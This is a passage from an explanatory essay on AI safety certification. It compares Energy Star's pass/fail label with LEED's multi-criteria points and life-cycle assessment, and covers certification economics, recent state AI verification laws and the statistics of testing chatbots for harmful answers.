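# Pass/fail labels such as Energy Star and multi-criteria life-cycle ratings as models for AI safety certification

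## What a certification threshold is, and what exists for AI

Certification means checking a product, process, person or organisation against stated requirements and attesting that it meets them. The US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Energy run Energy Star, which lets manufacturers put its blue label on products whose energy use meets the programme's requirement. LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a scheme of the non-profit U.S. Green Building Council, instead gives buildings points on several environmental criteria, and the total determines which of four levels, from Certified to Platinum, a building earns, if any. Some environmental labels also draw on life-cycle assessment, which counts a product's impacts from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal.

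Governments and researchers have suggested both kinds of scheme as templates for AI safety certification. The choice matters because developers who want a certificate will do the work that earns it, and meeting a requirement on one measured property takes different work than scoring well on a long list of items.

### Why certificates exist

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof took used cars as an example of what happens when buyers cannot see everything they pay for. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", but buyers do not, so buyers offer only an average price for any car. Owners of good cars then have little reason to sell, and the lemons take over the market.

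*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a firm that pays for safety staff and red-teaming (attacks on its own system to find faults) cannot charge more for the result, because a rival can make the same claims in its marketing for nothing. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and although it is evidence that investors have trouble judging AI companies, it does not show that they would pay for a certificate. The paper is also a publication of the Digital Trust Council and openly advocates certification.

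Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a developer that voluntarily publishes its systems' weaknesses gives regulators, litigants and competitors information they can use against it, while a developer that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Buyers also have limited reason to trust voluntary disclosures that nobody checks.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "credence attributes" for hidden qualities that outsiders can detect only through repeated observation. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Someone who has 100 conversations with it has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, while a tester who runs 100,000 can expect to see it about ten times. "Potemkin attributes", such as whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before release, stay hidden however long an outsider watches, because only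 insiders have the facts. A certifier with enough test runs can estimate a credence attribute from outside, but it needs access to the company to assess a Potemkin attribute.

### The parts of a certificate

The applicant seeks the certificate, the assessor examines the product, and the certifier issues the certificate. One organisation may be both assessor and certifier. Sometimes the applicant is also the certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Cihon and colleagues note that audits and legal liability can partly correct this. In verification, someone other than the applicant checks that the certified product performs as claimed.

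A criterion is a property that a certification scheme assesses, such as energy use or the rate of harmful answers. A measure expresses that property as a number, such as the kilowatt-hours a refrigerator uses in a year or the share of test questions to which a chatbot gives a harmful answer. The threshold is the value of the measure at which the outcome changes, for example from "not certified" to "certified". If a scheme combines several criteria into one score, each criterion has a numerical weight that sets how much it counts.

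A hypothetical certificate for chatbots scores two criteria from 0 to 100, avoidance of harmful answers and protection of private data. The threshold for the combined score is 60. A chatbot scores 40 on harmful answers and 90 on privacy. With equal weights, its total is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65, and it passes. If the certifier changes the weights to 0.7 for harmful answers and 0.3 for privacy, the total is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55, and the same chatbot fails.

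The chatbot passes under equal weights because a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. A scheme can prevent this by setting a floor, a minimum score on one criterion that must be met regardless of the other scores. With a floor of 50 on harmful answers, the chatbot fails whatever the weights are. Both of its scores are also proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the property that matters. The 40 comes from a set of test questions, but people care about how the chatbot will answer the public.

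### How many criteria, and how many outcomes

Energy Star has one criterion and is pass/fail, while LEED has many criteria and several grades. A designer can choose the number of criteria and the number of outcomes independently, though comparisons often treat these two differences as one. The two choices give four kinds of scheme, all of which exist.

| | Pass/fail | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| **One criterion** | Energy Star | EU energy label (A to G); AI Energy Score (stars) |
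| **Many criteria** | EU Ecolabel | LEED |

The EU energy label grades refrigerators, lamps, televisions and other products by energy efficiency. It appears on inefficient products as well as efficient ones, so shoppers can tell a C from an F, which they can't do with Energy Star's label. The EU Ecolabel has many environmental criteria, which vary by product group and are based on the product's whole life cycle, but shoppers see only whether a product has the flower logo.

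The AI Energy Score already rates AI models, but on energy use rather than safety. According to *AI Energy Score*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, testers run models on standard tasks such as summarisation, speech recognition or image generation. They use the same type of chip, Nvidia's H100, and the same settings for every model, and record how much energy the chip consumes. Stars are awarded relative to the other models tested on a task, with the most going to those that use the least energy. An unchanged model could therefore lose a star when more efficient models are added. The score also leaves out the energy used to train the model, so it covers much less than a life-cycle assessment would.

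Much of the argument about AI certificates is easier to follow if the choice between pass/fail and grades is kept separate from the choice between one criterion and several. People who object that a pass/fail label doesn't reward going beyond the threshold have a reason to want grades, which the A to G label provides on a single criterion. If the objection is instead that a single criterion leaves out other hazards, the remedy is more criteria, and the Ecolabel has many while still having only two outcomes. Neither objection alone is a reason to choose LEED, which combines grades with multiple criteria.

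### Gaming and threshold-chasing

Any threshold gives applicants a reason to meet it, and they can do so in ways its designers did not want. Gaming means raising the measured score without improving the property behind it, as when a pupil gets hold of the exam paper beforehand and memorises the answers. Threshold-chasing means making real improvements, but only as far as the threshold and only where they count towards it. For example, a pupil who needs 50 marks might honestly earn 52 by learning just enough of the examined material and never opening the chapters that the exam leaves out.

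The difference roughly matches two kinds of failure that Cihon and colleagues take from management research. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is false because the product does not meet the criteria, as happens when gaming succeeds. In "means-ends decoupling", the product meets the criteria, but the scheme's purpose still suffers because the criteria are too narrow or too rigid. One of their examples is an AI performance standard that developers meet by using more computing power, which raises energy consumption. Threshold-chasing does the most damage in schemes of this second kind, where the criteria omit important hazards.

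Gaming a certification and doing only what it requires also call for different remedies. Studies that Cihon and colleagues review favour repeated assessment over a single one, and assessors who gather their own evidence over assessors who read the applicant's documents. Both measures make gaming harder, but neither gives an applicant who has honestly met the criteria a reason to exceed them.

### Why AI policy looks to environmental labels

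In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, put forward Energy Star and LEED as examples for AI. In *Market Development* (2024), part of an AI accountability report, the agency argued that a market for trustworthy AI could grow if public or private bodies could "grade or otherwise certify" AI systems. It said both schemes help buyers decide, guide lawmakers and build trust, and it did not choose between them.

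NTIA offered little evidence for these models. Its figures, which come largely from the schemes' own publicity, are that a typical household can save about $450 a year by choosing Energy Star and that there are more than 185,000 LEED projects worldwide. They show that people use the labels, but not whether either design would work for a hazard that is harder to measure than electricity. NTIA did see credibility as a problem, and wanted verifiable standards and an open evaluation process. It did not settle whether government or private bodies should be in charge. It also raised the idea of a "liability safe harbor", a law that would shield certified companies from some lawsuits, to encourage them to take part.

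Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification systems for machine learning*, had already given a more careful reason for looking to environmental schemes. Bodies that write networking standards, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), did much of the early work on AI standards. Companies adopt networking standards because their products must follow them to join the network. A router that ignores the Wi-Fi standard, for example, can't connect to Wi-Fi devices. Machine learning lacks this pressure, because a model still runs if its developer ignores standards of good conduct.

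Matus and Veale argue that machine learning and sustainability both involve properties that buyers cannot easily observe, such as how a developer collected its data or how much carbon the training emitted. Both fields also have long value chains that spread work across many firms, with large inequalities between those at the centre and those at the edge. Matus and Veale therefore apply research on sustainability certification, particularly of commodities, to AI.

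If they are right, companies will not seek an AI certificate without some outside pressure. Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit reached a similar view after reviewing other sectors in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). Some companies seek certificates out of conviction or to help their brand, the "middle" of the market needs a commercial reason, and the least interested may need regulation. Some sustainability labels achieved little because shoppers did not recognise them. Pressure can also come from corporate customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, an auditing standard for data security, which became nearly compulsory without any law because large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers.

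The comparison with household goods is limited because software changes constantly, while a refrigerator stays much the same after its test. The more detailed a software certificate is, the sooner it may go out of date, a problem the British unit found in cybersecurity.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

Existing certificates and audit laws for AI examine either a company's procedures or a system's behavior. Those that examine procedures are more developed.

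To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an auditor checks that it has a working system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and controls. The certificate does not show how often the organisation's chatbot gives a harmful answer. When Cihon and colleagues surveyed AI certification in 2021, they found no certificates for management processes, so the standard fills a gap. Studies of ISO 14001, the equivalent for environmental management, give some reason to expect benefits. They found that certified companies more often had environmental management practices in place, and that these practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and companies that were already doing well may have been the most likely to apply.

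For IEEE CertifAIEd, an assessor judges a particular AI system on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, but much of the evidence concerns how the operator documents and manages the system. The Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label certifies digital services, such as apps and websites, and covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. It is closer to behaviour than ISO/IEC 42001 is, but its criteria suit online services in general, not the particular dangers of a very capable model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues used public documents to score ten AI governance instruments, and gave only the Digital Trust Label a "strong" mark for the signal it sends to the market, while ISO/IEC 42001 got "none".

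Much of the US campaign for certifying behaviour comes from Fathom, a non-profit with philanthropic funding. Under the model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government decides on safety outcomes, licensed private "independent verification organizations" check whether AI systems achieve them, and companies choose whether to take part. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an early version in which a company would seek certification in one risk area, such as children's safety, and receive some protection from liability in exchange. That version falls near Energy Star's cell of the table.

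Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut went further with Senate Bill 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) reports. That bill contained a verification pilot, which a second bill replaced with a substantially similar one, according to Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

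Under the replacement, Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers of AI models. An applicant must list the risks it covers and, for each one, propose an acceptable level of risk, a metric and a target for that metric. These targets are thresholds on a model's behaviour, with at least one for each risk, and the act includes no weights or rule for adding the results together. Verifiers must also have a procedure for reassessing a verified model if its developer makes a material change, for example to its training data. Developers get a modest benefit from taking part. They can present the verification in court in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, if the suit concerns a risk that the verification covers, but they cannot use it against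 the state's own enforcement.

Under the Connecticut act, verifiers propose the acceptable level of risk themselves, and the department then approves or rejects the verifiers. This leaves more to the verifiers than Fathom suggested when it welcomed the vote and described standards "set by the state". A developer could choose whichever of the five verifiers has the easiest targets. The department can counter this by removing a verifier whose process is ineffective or misleading, or whose flawed methods let through a model that went on to cause the harm in question.

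California's law changed considerably before it was enacted. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the 2025 draft of Senate Bill 813, under which private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. By the summer of 2026, the bill provided for a state commission and two standards, one for minimum compliance and a stricter one for advanced safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The two standards would have worked somewhat like a graded rating.

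The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September is more cautious. The official summary mentions neither the presumption nor the two standards, and it gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verifiers. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the framework is voluntary and covers AI systems and models, so it is aimed at their behaviour, but it has no threshold yet. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Business groups had told the legislature, in a letter the Assembly committee quotes, that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a field and lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct.

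Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first to mandate third-party safety audits "of frontier AI models". However, the auditor examines the developer rather than its models. From 2028, a large frontier developer (one that builds the most advanced models and has over $500 million in annual revenue) must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the act and assesses its internal controls. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains each deviation, and the developer publishes a summary.

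This is effectively certification of procedures, and developers set much of the standard themselves, because the act requires each company to write a safety framework and then follow it. An auditor could find full compliance at a company whose framework is weak. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would close part of that gap by requiring licensed verifiers to audit large developers twice a year and assess whether their frameworks are adequate.

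## The case for one pass/fail threshold

A product gets the Energy Star label based on a laboratory's measurement of the product itself, not an audit of the company's procedures. The case for a similar AI label rests on judging safety the same way, with one measurement and one threshold.

### How a refrigerator earns the label

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first decides whether a type of product is worth labelling. According to the ENERGY STAR website, the category must offer significant energy savings nationwide, and certified products must still have the features that buyers want. If certified products cost more than ordinary models, lower energy bills must repay the difference within a reasonable time. More than one manufacturer must be able to reach the required efficiency without relying on proprietary technology. Finally, energy use must be measurable and verifiable by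 testing. This last condition would matter most for AI, because it would exclude any hazard that nobody can test for, before any debate about where to set the threshold.

Laboratories test refrigerators by a procedure from the Department of Energy (DOE), which also sets the most electricity that a new refrigerator may legally use. To earn the label, a full-size refrigerator must use at least 10% less than that maximum, according to ENERGY STAR's *Refrigerators & Freezers Key Product Criteria*. The limit is a formula, because bigger refrigerators need more power. In Version 5.0 of the ENERGY STAR requirements, the yearly limit in kilowatt-hours for a model with automatic defrost, a freezer on top and no icemaker is

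7.26 × AV + 210.3

where AV is the volume in cubic feet, adjusted to give freezer space extra weight. With an adjusted volume of 20, the limit is 355.5, which rounds to 356. A model with the freezer at the side and an ice dispenser in the door has a different formula, 7.69 × AV + 397.9, which gives 552 for the same volume. A refrigerator of the second type can therefore carry the label while using 55% more electricity than a labelled one of the first type. It can even use more than an unlabelled top-freezer model, for which the legal maximum works out at about 395. The label compares a refrigerator only with others of its own type.

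Before using the Energy Star label, a manufacturer must get written certification from a body that EPA recognises, based on a test in a recognised laboratory. Outside certification became compulsory in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), a year after government investigators showed that the earlier process was open to fraud. EPA oversees more than 20 certification bodies and more than 500 laboratories, according to ENERGY STAR.

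Certified models then go on a public list. ENERGY STAR's *Refrigerators Qualified Product List* (2013) includes a small Absocold top-freezer model that used 309 kilowatt-hours a year, 21% below the legal maximum of 392. The label doesn't show the exact figure, but anyone can look it up on the list.

Verification continues after products go on sale. Each year the certification bodies retest a percentage of the certified models in a category, picking at least half of them at random. According to the Congressional Research Service, they choose the others for reasons such as earlier failures, high sales or a request from a competitor. Manufacturers pay for this testing, and DOE pays for a second set of tests on products it has reason to doubt.

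A model can lose the label without changing. EPA generally considers a stricter requirement once labelled products reach half of the market, or about 35% for long-lived appliances. In April 2008, after a year's notice to manufacturers, it raised the required saving for full-size refrigerators from 15% to 20% below the legal maximum. That year 1,278 of the 2,524 models on the US market lost their certification, according to Houde's *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018). The required saving is now 10%, but the legal maximum is much lower. Under Version 5.0, a top-freezer model with the Absocold's adjusted volume and no icemaker would have to stay within about 296 kilowatt-hours, so one using 309 would no longer qualify.

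### What the programme claims to have saved

EPA credits Energy Star and its partners with saving 5 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity and more than $500 billion in energy costs since 1992, and with preventing 4 billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Energy Star reports savings of 520 billion kilowatt-hours and $42 billion for 2020 alone.

These are an agency's estimates of its own programme's success. The agency acknowledges in a footnote that the emissions figures do not account for overlap with regulation, and legal limits on energy use were also making appliances more efficient. The totals include the programme's work with commercial buildings and factories, so they do not isolate the effect of labels on appliances such as refrigerators. They also do not show how many buyers would have chosen an efficient model anyway.

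There is better evidence that manufacturers value the label. Utility Dive's *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (2026) reports that after the Trump administration proposed to end the programme's funding for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave it $33 million and required the administration to spend the money. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, whose members include Trane and Schneider Electric, planned to lobby for long-term funding. Leadership of the programme is moving from EPA to DOE, and the transfer is due to finish in July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026).

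### Four arguments for a single line

EPA argues that the Energy Star label gives buyers "simple, credible, and unbiased information". Shoppers can use it without knowing what a kilowatt-hour is. Nearly 90% of American households recognise the label, and 45% of those surveyed had knowingly bought a labelled product in the previous year. However, Houde's study of refrigerator buyers gives reason to doubt that many people know what the label means.

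The measurement is also repeatable, because the test procedure is public and the government can buy a refrigerator in a shop and have a laboratory retest it. In January 2010, EPA announced that the makers of 21 refrigerator models had used an incorrect test procedure. A corrected test showed that the models used too much electricity, and they lost the label. Disputes over whether a company manages its risks well are harder to settle, because two competent auditors can read the same documents and disagree.

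A single criterion doesn't need weights. No experiment could have shown which weights were right for the hypothetical chatbot certificate. Energy Star still involves similar but less visible judgements, such as setting a higher limit for refrigerators with ice dispensers and allowing an extra 5% for "connected" models, which can respond to energy commands sent over a network. An AI scheme would face requests for similar allowances. For example, the maker of a coding assistant might ask for a different limit from the one for a companion chatbot for teenagers.

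Finally, a yes-or-no result is easy to write into a contract or a law. The US government gives labelled products preference in its purchasing, and a purchasing officer only has to check the list. Electric utilities and states use the label to decide who gets a rebate. Houde counted 87 utility programmes with rebates for labelled refrigerators in 2008 and 133 in 2010. During 2010 and 2011, 44 states also offered rebates, which ranged from $50 to $600. A contract or law can also use a graded rating if it names the lowest grade that qualifies. But then every utility and legislature has to choose its own minimum grade, and a manufacturer may have to meet several.

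### Why a coarser grade can tell buyers more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that a pass/fail label may leave the public better informed than a label showing the exact score, even though the certifier withholds a score it knows. Certification is often voluntary, and a mediocre firm that will not pay for a certificate showing its exact score may pay for one that puts it in the same group as better firms.

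In their simplest example, product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller knows its product's quality, while buyers can judge quality only from the certificate and value a product at its expected quality. Suppose applying for the certificate costs the seller *c* = 0.4, on the same scale.

If the certificate shows the exact score, a seller of quality *q* gets *q* − 0.4 by applying. If everyone below some level *x* stays out, each of them gets the group's average quality, *x*/2. A seller at *x* is indifferent, so *x* − 0.4 = *x*/2, and *x* is 0.8. Only the top fifth of sellers apply. Buyers learn the exact quality of those sellers' products, but they learn only that the other 80% are below 0.8.

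Now suppose the certifier reports only whether a product's quality is above 0.5. Products that pass average 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. Passing is worth 0.5 to a seller and costs 0.4, so the whole top half applies. Buyers can now separate the upper half of the market from the lower, though they can no longer tell a 0.55 product from a 0.95 one. Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure how wrong buyers are by the mean squared error, the average squared gap between a product's true quality and the buyers' estimate.

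| What the certificate shows (*c* = 0.4) | Who applies | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact score from 0.8 | Top 60% | 0.011 |

Pass/fail halves the error in this example, but a mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, halves it again. They prove that exact grading is never the most informative in their model, and that the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honors. Pass/fail is the better of the two in some cases where certification is expensive and poor products are common.

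The result depends heavily on the cost of applying. If *c* falls to 0.1, the error under exact scores is below 0.001, while the error under pass/fail stays at 0.021. If quality is evenly spread, pass/fail beats exact scores only when *c* is above roughly 0.31, almost a third of the range of quality. An AI developer's costs could well be high, since they include giving outsiders access and perhaps producing evidence that a litigant could use, but nobody has measured them on this scale.

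The argument also applies only to voluntary certificates. Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries and found that only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. If the law requires AI developers to take the test, the certifier doesn't need to hide their scores to get them to participate. The model also cannot show whether a label makes products safer, because it treats each product's quality as fixed and the test as perfect.

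In an extension of their basic model, Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that letter grades can be the most informative scheme when buyers already expect more of one firm than of another. They mention LEED's levels as an example. A single threshold can then be too low to interest the reputable firm or too high for the unknown one. Buyers probably do have different expectations of a famous AI laboratory and a new start-up, so this extension may fit AI better than the basic model does.

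### What refrigerator buyers did with the label

American refrigerators are a good test of whether a simple label helps, because shoppers also see a more detailed one. The mandatory yellow EnergyGuide label gives each model's yearly electricity use and estimated running cost. The economist Houde studied sales at a large US retailer from 2008 to 2011, when many refrigerators lost the Energy Star label but stayed on sale. Some lost it when the standard was tightened in 2008, and a few after retests in 2010. Houde could therefore compare sales of the same model with and without the label, controlling for price, rebates and local electricity costs.

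On average, buyers in the lowest of three income groups were willing to pay about $30 extra for the label, and those in the highest about $57. Separate estimates for the two events range from about $17 to $75 across events and income groups, and the $17 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These averages conceal very different kinds of buyer. Houde fitted a model with three types, inferring from sales patterns how common each was.

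| Household income | Consider local running costs | Rely on the Energy Star label | Ignore energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% |

The label matters most to the smallest group in every row. Those buyers valued it at $163 to $430, on top of the electricity they could expect to save. Yet in the 2010 data, the average labelled refrigerator used only 24 kilowatt-hours a year less than the average unlabelled one, worth less than $3 a year at average prices. Houde suggests that some people enjoy buying a green product, or take the label as a sign of general quality. The second possibility would be a serious problem for an AI safety label, because parents who see a label that a chatbot earned for rarely giving dangerous instructions might assume that the chatbot also protects their child's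 data.

Houde also simulated the market without the label. More buyers then worked out the running costs for themselves, so the label had been drawing attention away from the fuller information. Buyers were slightly better off without the label, by about $5 to $12 each in the main simulation, which is a small amount on a $1,300 refrigerator. The simulation holds manufacturers' products and prices fixed, so it leaves out any efficiency gains that manufacturers made to earn the label, even though many designed models to just meet the limit. It also leaves out the benefits of lower pollution. The finding weakens the claim that the label helps people choose, but it does not show whether the programme as a whole is worthwhile.

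The lesson only partly applies to AI. Appliance sellers must display standard energy figures on the EnergyGuide label, but AI products have no equivalent for safety, so a simple label would have less information to displace. Houde proposes letter grades as an improvement, but also cites research finding that, among Swiss cars graded from A to G, only an A raised the price. Buyers may therefore treat a graded scale as pass/fail.

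### Proposals for an Energy Star for AI

Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, proposed a rating system for algorithms in a 2022 book chapter. Brookings' *How incentive-based rating systems can mitigate online biases* describes the system as partly modelled on Energy Star. Turner Lee is mainly concerned with bias, for instance in loan decisions, and hopes companies will want a good rating to protect their reputations. At a Brookings panel that October, Turner Lee spoke of trying to "center consumers at the heart of this model" (Brookings transcript, 2022).

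The proposal differs from Energy Star in two ways. Under Turner Lee's plan, developers and the companies that license their algorithms would collect feedback from consumers, whereas Energy Star relies on a laboratory test. Feedback can reveal faults that testers did not think to look for, but it is less effective at revealing bias, because a rejected loan applicant usually cannot see how the algorithm treated other applicants. The mark would also mean something different. In TechTarget's *AI systems need Energy Star-like rating, says policy expert*, Turner Lee wants consumers to know whether a system meets federal standards. Every refrigerator on sale must already meet federal standards by law, and Energy Star identifies the ones that exceed them. Turner Lee's mark would be closer to a certificate of compliance, and it would require federal standards for AI systems.

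An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, likewise praises Energy Star for making complex products "more intelligible without dictating design choices". But its proposal is modeled mainly on the film industry's age ratings, with suggested categories such as "child-safe" or "expert-verified" for legal or medical use. It calls for independent evaluation against public criteria but proposes no measure or threshold. Both proposals borrow Energy Star's familiar label and voluntary participation more than its method of measuring one thing and setting one threshold.

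### What 3,000 harmless answers would prove

A certifier might certify a chatbot if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers are harmful. The certifier would draw prompts at random from a large collection of real ones, and graders would judge each answer.

If exactly 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, each answer has a 0.999 chance of being harmless, and the chance that *n* answers in a row are all harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The certifier wants a chatbot this bad to have no more than a 5% chance of getting through:

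0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

To pass, a chatbot must therefore respond to 2,995 prompts without a single harmful answer. Here, 95% confidence means that a chatbot whose rate of harmful answers is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, assuming the developer gets only one attempt. If the certifier allows one harmful answer, the test needs about 4,740 prompts.

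A computer can put thousands of questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, so 3,000 is not many. But a stricter threshold needs more prompts, and showing that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful takes about 3 million. The test can also fail chatbots that are safer than the threshold requires. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in 2,000 times, half the rate the threshold allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 prompts without one. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1 in 58,000.

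If the graders miss one harmful answer in five, the certifier needs about 3,750 prompts to reach the same confidence.

More important, the calculation covers only prompts like those in the collection. Suppose the collection is entirely in English, but 1% of the chatbot's users write in a language in which one answer in ten is harmful. Those users alone bring the overall rate of harmful answers to 1 in 1,000, yet the test could miss the fault however many English prompts it used. If the collection included their language in proportion to its use, about 30 of the 3,000 prompts would be in it. Thirty harmless answers in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a harmful-answer rate above about 1 in 10 in that language.

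People who want a harmful answer are a harder problem because they do not choose their prompts at random. Someone looking for instructions for a weapon can rephrase the request hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. A chatbot can fail very rarely on ordinary questions and still give a harmful answer every time a request is worded the right way. A low failure rate also does not rule out frequent failures in long conversations, if the test used only single questions, or in uses that become popular only after the test.

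Refrigerators are unusually easy to test because the way people use them has little effect on how much electricity they consume, which is partly why Houde chose them. A laboratory result therefore holds fairly well in any kitchen. With a chatbot, what people type largely determines whether the answer is harmful. An accurate certificate would have to state something like "fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful answers to single questions in English, of the kind that customers asked last spring". That is useful to know, but a buyer is likely to read a much broader assurance into a pass/fail label.

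## The case for a weighted rating on many criteria

A certificate that covers privacy and the developer's conduct as well as harmful answers leaves buyers with less to assume about a chatbot, and grades would give the developer a reason to go beyond the minimum. LEED grades buildings on many criteria, and proposals for AI certificates in 2020 and 2026 borrowed from it.

### How a building earns its points

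Version 5 of LEED opened for registration in April 2025, and earlier versions were due to stop taking new projects on 30 June 2026, according to Ayers Saint Gross' *Keeping Up with LEED v5* (2026). A new building must first satisfy 16 prerequisites, which earn no points. Some set a minimum standard, such as for energy efficiency. Others only require an assessment. For example, the design team must estimate the carbon emissions from making the building's materials, but it doesn't have to reduce them.

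The team then chooses among optional credits worth up to 110 points. *LEED v5 for Building Design and Construction (BD+C)* (2025), a fact sheet from the Canada Green Building Council (CAGBC), lists the credits in eight categories.

| Category | Points available | Largest credit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and atmosphere | 33 | Energy efficiency (10) |
| Materials and resources | 18 | Lower-carbon materials (6) |
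| Location and transportation | 15 | Compact, well-connected site (6) |
| Indoor environmental quality | 13 | Occupants' experience, such as daylight and noise (7) |
| Sustainable sites | 11 | Rainwater management (3) |
| Project priorities | 10 | Regional and innovative measures (9) |
| Water efficiency | 9 | Lower water use (8) |
| Integrative process | 1 | Early joint planning (1) |

A building needs 40 points to be Certified, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum, the same cut-offs as in version 4.

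The number of points available in a category sets its weight. Energy accounts for 30% of the total and water for 8%. Within those limits, a team can pursue whichever points are cheapest for its site. An office beside a railway station earns location points that a rural school cannot get, but the school can make up the difference with solar panels. One scheme can therefore cover very different buildings, which would be useful for AI products too.

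This flexibility lets points in one category make up for missing points in another. A building that meets the prerequisites could reach Gold without any of the 33 energy points, because the other categories offer 77. Version 5 limits this at the highest level, Platinum, where a high total is not enough. According to *LEEDv5 + Climate Solutions Now* (2025), a presentation for Maryland colleges, a new Platinum building must earn all five points for electrification and eight of the ten for energy efficiency. It must also get all its energy from renewable sources and cut the carbon emissions from its materials by 20%.

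The value of a point also depends on how it is calculated. Ayers Saint Gross, an architecture firm, rescored a Maryland college building that has no irrigation and uses a third less water indoors than the baseline. Version 4 gave it two points for indoor water and two for outdoor water. Version 5 combines indoor and outdoor water, and irrigation makes up about four-fifths of the baseline, so the same water use counts as an 88% saving and could earn up to eight points.

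Project teams mostly use documents to show that they have earned LEED points. Metropolis' *Will the New Version of LEED Be Better?*, written while version 5 was still a draft, notes that LEED has never required much on-site verification of new buildings. Version 5 requires owners to share metered energy and water data for five years, which could show where a building falls short of its design.

AIA's *What you should know about LEED version 5* reports the U.S. Green Building Council's claim that LEED buildings reduce energy needs, water use and waste by more than 20% and sell for 21.4% more. If the price difference is real, it is the sort of reward AI developers lack. But the council runs LEED, and developers of expensive offices may be more likely to seek a certificate.

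### What life-cycle assessment adds

LEED is a points scheme, not a full life-cycle assessment. A team can assess the life cycle of the whole building to earn up to six of the 110 points, or use simpler methods to earn fewer. The international standards for life-cycle assessment are ISO 14040, which sets out the framework, and ISO 14044, which sets out the detailed requirements. *Environmental management* (2025), from the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, reproduces ISO 14044 as a draft national standard. An assessment under these standards has four phases.

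Analysts begin by defining the goal and scope, including which processes to count. They also choose a functional unit, the amount of service they will use to compare products. A sensible unit for comparing paper cups with a ceramic mug would be 1,000 hot drinks, because one mug replaces many paper cups.

The next step is the inventory, a list of everything that goes into and comes out of each stage. For the mug, it would include clay, kiln fuel, hot water for washing and the broken pieces at the end.

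In the impact assessment, analysts assign the inventory items to categories such as climate change or acidification and convert them to a common unit. A kilogram of methane, for example, counts as roughly 28 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

Finally, in the interpretation, analysts work out which stages matter most, check for missing data and test whether different assumptions would change the conclusions.

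The result is a profile with a separate figure for each kind of impact. Its main advantage over a single measurement is that a manufacturer can't improve the profile by moving the damage to a stage of the product's life that nobody counts.

Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to assess the resource use of AI models this way. For a batch of queries, they add up the resources used to run the model, a share of those used to manufacture the chips, and a share of those used for experiments and training, which is spread over all the queries the model will ever answer. If experiments and training used 1,000 megawatt-hours, they would add 1 watt-hour to each query for a model that answers a billion queries in its lifetime, and 0.1 for one that answers ten billion. The AI Energy Score would not reflect this difference because it measures only the running of a model.

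Developers can also shift computing between stages. Fernandez and colleagues point out that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more computing power per answer to achieve results that would otherwise need more training. Measuring training alone would understate the computing power these models use.

### From a profile to a score

To turn a profile into one score, a certifier has to make kilograms and litres comparable and decide how much each impact matters. The usual formula is

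S = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

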